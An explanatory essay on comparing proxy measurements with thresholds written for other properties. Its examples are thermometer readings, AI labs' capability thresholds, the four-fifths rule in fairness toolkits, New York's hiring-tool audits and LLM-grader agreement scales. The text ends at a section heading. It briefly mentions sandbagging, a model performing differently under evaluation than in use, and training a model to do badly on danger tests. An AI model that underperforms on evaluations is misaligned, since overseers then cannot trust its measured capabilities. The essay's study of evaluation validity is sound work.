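# Scoring AI systems on proxy metrics against thresholds written for other properties

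## Measured quantity, target property and threshold

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies, auditors and regulators use the results to decide, for instance, whether a hiring tool treats groups of applicants fairly or whether a new model needs stronger security before release. Such decisions usually depend on a threshold, a cutoff value that changes a verdict or triggers an action. The property a threshold was written for can be slow, expensive or dangerous to measure, so evaluators often measure something related and compare the result with the cutoff. Whether this gives the same verdict as measuring the property itself depends on facts that evaluators do not always collect.

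Fever is a simple example from medicine. Doctors commonly define it as a core body temperature of at least 38 °C. Suppose a parent measures 37.6 °C in a child's armpit and concludes that the child has no fever, while the child's core temperature is 38.1 °C. The thermometer measured the armpit correctly and the 38 °C threshold is sound, but the parent compared an armpit temperature with a threshold for core temperature.

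Gaps of this size are common. In *The diagnostic accuracy of digital, infrared and mercury-in-glass thermometers*, Pecoraro, Petri and colleagues (2020) reviewed 46 studies covering 12,602 patients. Taking the rectal reading as the best practical measure of core temperature, they found that armpit readings were lower by an average of 0.67 °C with digital thermometers and 0.55 °C with mercury ones. They also pooled studies that applied a 38 °C threshold to both a rectal reading and a reading from another site. Ear thermometers detected 77% of the fevers and forehead (temporal artery) thermometers 76%, and both correctly cleared nearly everyone without a fever. Among 1,000 patients of whom 300 have a fever, forehead thermometers would miss 72 fevers and give 28 false alarms. A forehead reading above 38 °C is therefore strong evidence of a fever, but a lower reading does not rule one out.

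### From a proxy reading to a verdict

The parent's mistake has a general form. Let T be the target property, the quantity or condition that a threshold is about, and let c be the threshold, where the rule is to act if T is at or above c. The evaluator measures a proxy, P, in place of T, usually because P is cheaper, faster or safer to measure. P comes out below c, and the evaluator concludes that T is also below c.

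Inferring from a measured quantity P that a system meets a threshold for a target property T is valid if P and T are the same quantity. Otherwise, the inference needs a further premise about what a given value of P implies about T. The data or argument for that premise is the linking evidence. An evaluator who applies a cutoff for T to P without evidence that it carries over is using a borrowed threshold.

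For the thermometer the link is easy to write down:

P = T − b + e

Here b is the average gap between the two readings and e is a random error that averages out to zero. If P is below c, it follows only that T is below c + b − e. With b at 0.67, an armpit reading just under 38 °C is compatible with a core temperature of almost 38.7 °C, before any allowance for random error. The sign of b matters as much as its size. Because the armpit reads low, a reading below 38 °C does not reliably rule out fever, while a reading above 38 °C is even stronger evidence of fever than it appears. With a proxy that reads high, the readings above the threshold are the unreliable ones. A borrowed threshold can therefore be reliable in one direction, but an evaluator who does not know b cannot tell which.

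Core and armpit temperatures share a unit, and a nurse can take both from the same patient within minutes. AI evaluators can rarely compare a proxy with its target so directly. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) differ from rulers and scales because they measure abstract constructs for which no definite metric exists. For example, there is no unit conversion from a score on a virology quiz to the amount of help a novice would get in a laboratory. The difference between medicine and AI is one of degree, since Pecoraro and colleagues call rectal temperature itself just a proxy for a true body temperature that nobody observes. Still, doctors have a reference measurement that other doctors accept, whereas AI evaluators mostly have to build theirs.

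Psychologists have long faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and they call the property at stake construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. One school of thought, begun by Messick in 1989 and later refined by Kane, locates validity in the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement with its interpretation and use, as *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains. Linking evidence is that idea applied to a cutoff. On this view, nobody can certify a test as valid once and for all, because the same mathematics score might be good evidence for one decision and poor evidence for another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*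 (2026) points out that policymakers care less about any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance.

Benchmark papers often give no evidence that scores reflect the target property. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Anyone who attaches a threshold to a benchmark without evidence of construct validity has to get that evidence from another source.

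### Four ways a proxy can differ from its target

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that authors state a score's intended interpretation, the population, how they ran the test and the decision the score will inform. A proxy can differ from its target in each of these respects.

- Quantity: an auditor works out how often a screening tool wrongly flags people in each group, then judges the ratio by the four-fifths rule, a US guideline about hiring rates.
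- Population: a medical board sets a pass mark for human candidates, and a developer applies it to a chatbot.
- Test conditions: a developer tests a version of a model that refuses dangerous questions, and reads the low score as the most that an attacker could get out of it.
- Role in the decision: a company picks a cutoff to decide which models deserve a closer look, and a reader takes a score under it as proof of safety.

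A pass mark rests on assumptions about the population taking the test, even when everyone sits the same exam. Examiners rely on the fact that a person who answers a question correctly will usually do so again when the wording changes a little. Language models can be markedly sensitive to small, harmless changes in their input. This is a large part of why *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, finds a mismatch between how models behave under test and the assumptions that evaluators inherited from testing humans.

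OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets fairly demanding test conditions. To account for determined adversaries, OpenAI commits to testing at the highest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The framework still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out its capabilities. It also lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real use, as a research concern.

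Thresholds serve different purposes. A screen prompts a closer look, a legal limit creates a duty regardless of what a closer look would find, and a safeguard trigger commits a company to expensive precautions. These purposes call for different numbers even when the measured quantity is the same. A screen in particular should be set low enough to catch nearly every case that matters, even though this produces some false alarms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates two of these purposes. Its Critical Capability Levels are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to go off earlier, when a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. A model that crosses an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan, and if its abilities turn out to be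 still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert. Reporting that model as having reached the critical level would confuse the two thresholds, even if every number in the report were right.

### Why evaluators use proxies, and when a proxy is sound

Evaluators use proxies when the target property is hard to measure. Nurses often take temperatures at the ear because rectal thermometers are impractical and uncomfortable and, in rare cases, perforate the bowel or spread infection. The reasons in AI are similar but weightier. Careful studies are expensive and slow, and OpenAI says it uses automated tests because of the pace at which it now releases models. Some targets are too dangerous to observe directly, since evaluators can't let novices finish a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them. Decisions about a model also have to be made before it causes harm. OpenAI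 tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause would be immediate or irremediable, so it can't wait to observe the target property itself.

A proxy can be sound if it has a cutoff worked out for the proxy itself. Mayo Clinic's *Fever*, a first-aid guide, sets the cutoff at 38 °C for a rectal reading and 37.2 °C for an armpit reading. By that rule the child with an armpit reading of 37.6 °C has a fever, and the parent gets the right answer from the same cheap thermometer. The 0.8 °C difference between the two cutoffs agrees with *So, what's best?*, a comparison of thermometers in a low-resource tropical setting, where armpit readings averaged 0.80 °C below rectal ones. The average from Pecoraro and colleagues suggests a slightly smaller difference. However, Mayo Clinic keeps the 38 °C cutoff for the ear and forehead, where the pooled studies suggest that it misses about a quarter of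 fevers.

OpenAI's rulebook has the same design on paper. Its automated tests "measure proxies" and have their own "indicative thresholds", scores that the company fixes in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. (A capability threshold is a level of ability, set by a developer or a law, at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.) Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert attempts to misuse the model, are meant to validate the automated results. If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. That conclusion about the target property rests on proxy scores, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that the indicative thresholds are set correctly.

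OpenAI's 2025 rulebook defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by real-world ability, which is not the same thing as a benchmark score. A model can meet the threshold by, for example, being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI reported strong results for its unreleased model Astra and concluded, with the help of expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability. That was the right strength of claim for the evidence at the time, and the company tightened security at once, without waiting for certainty, while it continued testing. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evidence had persuaded it that Astra meets the threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety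 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the rulebook, so the 2025 wording may not last.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), is a harder case to judge. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on perplexity limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. These limits would be written for the proxy itself, as they should be. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he also offered some evidence linking perplexity to capability: GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's current test data, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. But the test data came from OpenAI's own code, so another company's 0.76 on other text would be a different quantity. Pachocki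 acknowledges this in his post, and adds that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that a week later the company was proposing perplexity alongside other evaluations.

### Random error, badly placed cutoffs and Goodhart's law

Three other problems produce wrong verdicts and are easy to confuse with a borrowed threshold.

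Random measurement error is the e in the equation above. For digital armpit thermometers, Pecoraro and colleagues found that 95% of differences from core temperature fall within roughly 1.16 °C of the average gap. Averaging repeated readings reduces this error but not b, because the average of a hundred armpit readings is still an armpit temperature. Similarly, an AI benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover. Random error also limits what a corrected cutoff can do. To catch 97.5% of people whose core is at exactly 38 °C, an armpit cutoff would have to be 38 − 0.67 − 1.16, or about 36.2 °C, to allow for both the gap and the scatter. That is near the bottom of the normal range, so almost every healthy person would count as feverish. Here good linking evidence shows that no armpit cutoff can rule out fever at that level of confidence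 without also flagging almost everyone who is healthy.

A threshold can also be set at the wrong level for the quantity it was written for. Doctors have no agreed threshold for fever, and the usual values range from 37.7 to 38.3 °C. A doctor who thinks 38 °C is too high is arguing about c and T, and would make the same argument with a perfect thermometer. Likewise, a better test will not settle disputes over how capable a model should be before safeguards become compulsory.

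Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" there means something people aim at, which is a different sense from target property.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

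- Regressional: to select for a high proxy score is also to select for lucky noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally around zero, in the bell-curve way, a proxy score of 10 goes with an average goal value of only 5.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can register.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy and the goal stays put. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.
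- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, game the measure.

How far a high score can mislead about the goal depends on how the discrepancy between the two is distributed. *On Goodhart's law* models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy follows a bell curve. When extreme discrepancies are common enough, a higher measure goes with a lower goal among the top scorers.

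Goodhart's law describes a measure that was linked to its target until people began optimising for it. A borrowed threshold never had such a link to the measure it is applied to, so it can fail without any optimisation. The two problems can overlap because evidence linking a score to the target property can go out of date. A developer who trains a model on questions much like those in a danger test, or trains it to do badly on them, changes what a given score implies. The extremal mechanism, in which a link fails outside the range where it was observed, may matter more because it requires no gaming. A study that establishes what a test score implies for one year's models covers the range of ability those models had, and the next year's models may fall outside it.

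## The four-fifths rule applied to other measures of bias

The best-known threshold in fairness testing is 0.8, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 to compare hiring rates between groups. Developers and auditors have since applied it to mortgage approvals, false positive rates and the scores that software gives to job applicants.

### What the rule compares

US employment law covers intentional discrimination and also disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but screens out one group much more than another, as a written test might. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures so that employers would face one consistent policy on hiring tests.

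Under the four-fifths rule in the Guidelines, an investigator calculates the selection rate of each race, sex and ethnic group, which is the number of people the employer selected divided by the number who applied. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, and generally do not regard a ratio above 0.8 that way. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of an employer who selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, so the agencies would look more closely.

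The four-fifths rule compares the rate at which members of each group received something they wanted with the rate for the group that did best, using decisions an employer has already made about real applicants.

Even the agencies allowed exceptions to the rule in both directions. A smaller difference could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if the numbers were small. Raghavan and Kim show why sample size matters with two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the small firm had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would also have been 0.67, but against men.

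No official document explains why the number is 0.8. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to California guidance of 1972 and found only an anecdotal account of the meeting behind it. In that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test as the first step but knew that the state's enforcement consultants could not run one in practice. One camp wanted a cutoff of 70% and another wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. A practice that passed the 80% test would need no further statistics. By 1974, federal contract-compliance officials were using the same figure to trigger closer scrutiny. When the Guidelines appeared, the EEOC faced up to an estimated 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to decide which to do first.

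A ratio below 0.8 was a reason to investigate. In their questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies called the rule "a practical means of keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies". A ratio above 0.8 also had consequences, because an employer whose test showed no adverse impact did not have to prove that the test predicted anything about the job. Such proof was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8.

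Courts never adopted the ratio as the legal test. A disparate-impact case has three stages. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The impact ratio bears only on the first stage, where judges have generally preferred tests of statistical significance, which estimate how likely a gap of that size would be by chance. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". In 2021 a federal court in Iowa held that an employer could not defeat a claim merely by satisfying the four-fifths rule.

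### The rule's legal status in late 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from this area for much of the past two years. After an executive order by President Trump in April 2025, the EEOC told staff in an internal memorandum to close most pending charges based only on disparate impact and to issue letters letting the complainants sue for themselves, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII insofar as they provide for liability for disparate effects alone.

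The agencies then began to remove the Guidelines themselves. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the government's personnel office deleted references to them from civil service regulations effective July 31, and the Labor Department's version, which covered federal contractors, lapsed on October 26. On October 16 the EEOC, whose version matters most to private employers, sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the "interpretive" portions of that version, which probably include the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed publication for November and an effective date in January 2027, but no report of publication had appeared by early December. The four-fifths rule therefore formally remains in effect for private employers, although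 the EEOC has largely stopped the work it was meant to guide. On October 28 the commission also voted to withdraw its guidance on criminal records, and according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026), it was expected to keep leaving disparate-impact charges to private lawsuits.

Title VII itself has not changed. An employer must still justify a selection procedure that causes a disparate impact, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming disparate-impact liability, New Jersey has written it into rules that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois has banned uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect. The 0.8 threshold is also likely to outlast the Guidelines, because vendors have built it into their software and audit reports.

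### How the rule became a software metric

Computer scientists met the four-fifths rule mainly through *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a 2015 paper by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues. It defines a "disparate impact" metric for a data set in which each person has a yes-or-no outcome C and belongs either to a majority group (X = 1) or to a minority group (X = 0). The data set has disparate impact if

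Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

This formula looks like the federal rule in mathematical notation. Watkins and Chen rewrote the rule's wording one change at a time to find out which changes are needed to turn it into the formula.

1. The original states that federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.
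2. The agencies and the word "evidence" drop out, so that a ratio below four-fifths now *defines* disparate impact. The later stages of a legal case vanish with them.
3. "Selection rate" becomes "positive outcome rate", and the rule now covers any decision with a good and a bad answer, such as a loan.
4. "Race, sex, or ethnic group" becomes any attribute with two values. Several racial groups, each of which the original compares separately, collapse into insiders and outsiders.
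5. "The group with the highest rate" becomes "the majority group".
6. The definition is applied to a particular data set, and whoever happens to be in the file becomes the relevant population.

Watkins and Chen consider the third step a legitimate generalisation if it keeps the assumption that one of the two outcomes is the good one. They reject the second, fourth and fifth steps. The fifth changes the arithmetic as well as the law. Suppose an employer selects 50% of a majority group and 70% of a minority group. Under the federal rule, the ratio is 50/70, or 0.71, which fails the 0.8 threshold. Under the 2015 metric, it is 70/50, or 1.4, which passes. Developers can fix this by requiring the ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25 (1/0.8), which makes the order of the groups irrelevant, but the legal meaning of this two-sided version is unclear.

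Feldman and colleagues described their use of the four-fifths value as "notational convenience only", though many of their readers have been less careful. Watkins and Chen concede that the paper's influence on later software is hard to establish.

Watkins and Chen then surveyed seven fairness toolkits, software packages that test a model for differences between groups, as they stood in February 2022. Six suggested an 80% threshold.

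| Toolkit | Its name for the ratio | Suggests 80%? | How it presents the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Impact parity | Yes | Applies 0.8 to 1.25 to several other measures too |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Disparate impact ratio | Yes | Uses it in a tutorial on medical spending |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 4/5 test | Yes | Describes it as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces |
| Einstein (Salesforce) | Disparate impact | Yes | Shows it in a demonstration; a featured customer is in finance |
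| Mortgage Fairness Monitor (Fairplay) | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | Sorts lending results into bands at 80% and 90% |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | Yes | Flags ratios outside 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | Selection rate ratio | No | Suggests no threshold and warns about moving measures between settings |

The mortgage tool is an odd case because the main fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule. H2O.ai's own workflow paper conceded that it was unclear whether 80% was relevant to measures other than the impact ratio. Fairlearn, which suggests no cutoff, accounted for about 390,000 of the 675,000 downloads of the four toolkits with public figures, so a simple count of toolkits overstates how many users saw a suggested cutoff. However, Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, did not find one, and used the 80% from IBM's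 toolkit instead.

### Selection rates, rejection rates and error rates

Aequitas extended the rule furthest. According to its documentation, an audit would pass if a group's value on a measure, such as the false positive rate, was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's value. This applied the same limits to error rates as to hiring rates. A short calculation shows why those limits cannot work for both.

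Suppose an employer's screening tool advances 96% of one group and 99% of another. The impact ratio is 96/99, or 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold. But the tool rejects 4% of the first group and 1% of the second, a fourfold difference that far exceeds the equivalent limit of 1.25 (the reciprocal of 0.8). Either ratio might be the right one to worry about, depending on how much harm a rejection does, but the 0.8 threshold was written for selection rates.

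There is also no fixed conversion between the two ratios. If the best-treated group has a selection rate s, the lowest rate that passes the four-fifths rule is 0.8s, and the corresponding rejection rates are 1 − s and 1 − 0.8s. The table shows what just passing the rule on selection implies for rejection.

| Best group's selection rate | Lowest passing rate | Rejection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
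|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% and 20.8% | 20.8 |
| 90% | 72% | 10% and 28% | 2.8 |
| 55.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% and 55.6% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 8% | 90% and 92% | 1.02 |

The four-fifths rule and a limit of 1.25 on the ratio of rejection rates set the same cutoff only when the highest group's selection rate is five-ninths, or about 56%. Above that rate, the rejection limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and below it the limit is looser. For example, an employer who selects 10% of one group and 5% of another fails the four-fifths rule but passes the rejection test, because the ratio of rejection rates is 95/90, or about 1.06.

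The four-fifths rule can mislead when employers differ in selectivity, even if it is applied only to selection rates. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point, while the second passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points. It is far from obvious that the first employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

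A tool's false positive rate is the share of people it flags among those it should not flag. If a fraud detector wrongly flags 1% of honest customers in one group and 1.5% in another, the ratio is 1.5 and it fails Aequitas's test, although the difference is only five in every thousand honest customers. A detector that wrongly flags 40% and 48% has a ratio of 1.2 and passes, although the difference is 80 in every thousand. Justifying 1.25 here would require a reason to think that harm from false alarms becomes serious at that ratio, and the compromise between 70% and 90% in California is not such a reason. Auditors also need more information to calculate a false positive rate than a selection rate, because they have to know who was honest, not just how many people applied and were selected.

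### New York's median test

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. The implementing rule, in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), defines the impact ratio in two ways. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the federal calculation. The notice describes this comparison as consistent with the federal Guidelines.

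Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it (the "scoring rate"), and divides each share by the highest group's share. A scoring rate looks like a selection rate, but it doesn't measure who was selected, because the employer may use a cutoff other than the median.

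Neither ratio has a pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), state that the law does not require any specific action on the results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, a worked example for a "culture fit" score gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33, with no comment on whether these ratios are acceptable. Readers have applied their own pass mark, usually 0.8.

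Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the published ratio is 1.0 when the auditor follows the city's rule exactly. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and their ratio is 0.25.

The median can also mislead by producing a ratio below four-fifths when selection rates are equal. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If the employer rejects only the bottom 20 people, ten of each sex, then 90% of both groups advance and the ratio of selection rates is 1.0.

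With some assumptions about the scores, an auditor could estimate how far off the median test is likely to be. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the men's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation, and equal numbers of each apply. About 54% of men and 46% of women are then above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. Among the top tenth of applicants the ratio is about 0.70, and among the top hundredth about 0.59. With these scores, the median ratio is too high whenever the employer selects fewer than half of applicants, and the error grows as the employer becomes more selective. In the thermometer example's terms, the gap b depends on the employer's cutoff, which the published audit doesn't have to include.

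The median test would be reasonable evidence about an employer who advances roughly the top half of candidates. For other employers, the obvious remedy is to calculate the ratio at the cutoff they use or at many cutoffs. In *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues examined the city's earlier proposal and its final measure. They proposed alternatives that they argue handle differently shaped score distributions better and take better account of cutoffs. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the score distribution. Neither change would by itself provide a pass mark. The four-fifths rule was written for the ratio at the employer's real cutoff, so an average over all cutoffs would need its own threshold.

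### Published audits under Local Law 144

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found no public city register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit, and put the figures into a common format. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

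In 53% of the audits at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That alone is weak evidence of widespread trouble, because an audit can contain more than twenty ratios. The city requires separate calculations by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 reports exceeded 0.8. The two findings are more compatible than they seem. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one. Real ratios are not independent and the samples differ, so this is only a rough check. It does show that an audit is much more likely to contain a ratio below 0.8 than any single ratio is to fall below it, particularly when some of the groups are tiny. In the city's own selection example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance,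 for a ratio of 0.79, and one more would have raised it to 0.90.

All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, or a combination of categories, and none came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected or scored at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing data are a bigger problem than the choice of cutoff. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, auditors may not guess it, and 83% of the audits reported missing information for some applicants. Some were missing it for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x applicants have unknown demographics, the group's true selection rate lies between

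S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

The lower bound assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and were rejected, and the upper bound assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. For example, if 40 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected and the best group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 0.8. With 20 unknown applicants, the group's true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0.

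By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is not a measured violation rate, because it rests on the most pessimistic assumption, that all the missing applicants come from one group. The researchers themselves say this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Several other findings weaken any verdict based on the 0.8 threshold. In 54% of audits at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the city's definition requires. Some auditors had evidently divided by another group's rate, much as in the fifth step of Watkins and Chen's derivation. Employers may rely on data pooled from several companies, each of which may set its own cutoff, and some reports from different employers shared so many identical figures that they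 probably came from the same analysis. The 116 audits are therefore not all independent evidence. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and in some of these the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group a ratio near 1, however the tool treats real applicants.

One auditor nevertheless marked tools as having "passed" various standards, including some that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

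### A cheap screen and a design target

The four-fifths rule can reasonably be defended as a screen. It needs only a few counts and a division, so an overworked investigator can apply it to thousands of employers and then concentrate on the worst ones. An employer flagged by mistake has to explain the disparity. Raghavan and Kim, who are critical of the rule, point out a less obvious advantage of all tests that compare selection rates. These tests don't rely on records of who turned out to be a good employee. If a firm discriminated in the past and trains a model on its old decisions, the model will look accurate when judged against those decisions. A comparison of selection rates will still show the gap, and the firm will have to explain it. These tests can also push firms to look for a model that is about as accurate but has a smaller disparity, and research suggests that such models often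 exist.

The defence of the four-fifths rule as a simple screen is weaker than it once was, because statistical tests were a burden in 1972 and any laptop can run them now. A screen should also err towards false alarms, but the 80% threshold was chosen as the midpoint between 70% and 90%, without that aim. An employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes, even though, with 1,000 applicants in each group, it turns away 170 more Black applicants than white ones.

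Raghavan and Kim's main objection is that developers use the impact ratio differently from investigators. An investigator calculates it to find out whether a practice disadvantaged some past applicants, while a developer adopts it as a fairness metric for a model's future decisions. In the research literature, the learning algorithm is instructed to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths, instead of the most accurate model overall. Commercial vendors often run a set of tests, remove the data attributes that contribute most to any significant gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. A ratio of 0.82 is then no longer much evidence about the hiring process, because the developer adjusted the model until it passed, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

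A model can pass the four-fifths rule without being fair or useful. One that picks applicants at random is useless, but it passes any comparison of selection rates, given enough applicants. A firm can also choose a cutoff score at which the selection rates are close, even though the ranking above the cutoff strongly favours one group. If a recruiter then works down the ranking, the pass hides the resulting disparity. The ratio also depends on the test data, so a firm worried about one group's rate can add more well-qualified members of that group, which changes the ratio but not the model. Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply, and a model that passes on New York applicants may fail in Atlanta. Watkins and Chen make a related complaint about the "disparate impact remover" in many toolkits, which adjusts the data until the ratio passes. A legal remedy, by contrast, requires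 someone to find out what caused the disparity.

The developer also has information that the investigator lacks. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so anyone looking back has to make do with selection rates. A developer building a model to predict, say, whether employees will stay for two years has past employees' records, including who stayed. Raghavan and Kim therefore want audits before deployment to report three further things:

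- Predictive validity: how well the model's predictions match what happened, measured at the cutoffs the employer intends to use.
- Differential validity: whether the model predicts as well for one group as for another. A tool can select 20% of each group and be right about most of its picks in one and few in the other.
- Subgroup calibration: whether the same score means the same thing in each group, so that applicants who score 70 are equally likely to stay whatever their race or sex.

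These measures rely on past records, which can be biased. If managers gave women unfairly low performance reviews, a model that reproduces the reviews will look accurate and well calibrated. Comparing selection rates avoids this problem, so Raghavan and Kim would keep that comparison in the audit alongside the other three. They would not let a passed audit protect a firm from later legal challenge, because that would give firms a reason to choose whichever data set produced a pass.

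## Agreement scales applied to automated graders

Many AI evaluations ask for medical advice, essays or legal analysis, which no answer key can score. Evaluators often have a second language model grade the answers, because human experts are slow and expensive. To check this grader, they have people grade a sample of the same answers, measure how closely the two sets of grades agree, and compare the result with a conventional cutoff. In *LAMUS* (2026), for example, researchers used a language model to label sentences in US court opinions by their role in the argument. Cohen's kappa, a measure of the model's agreement with human checkers, was 0.85. A widely used scale calls anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", and the researchers concluded that the model was reliable for this work.

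The target property is whether the grades are accurate enough for the decision that depends on them, but two statisticians devised the scale in 1977 to describe how well two neurologists agreed when diagnosing multiple sclerosis.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

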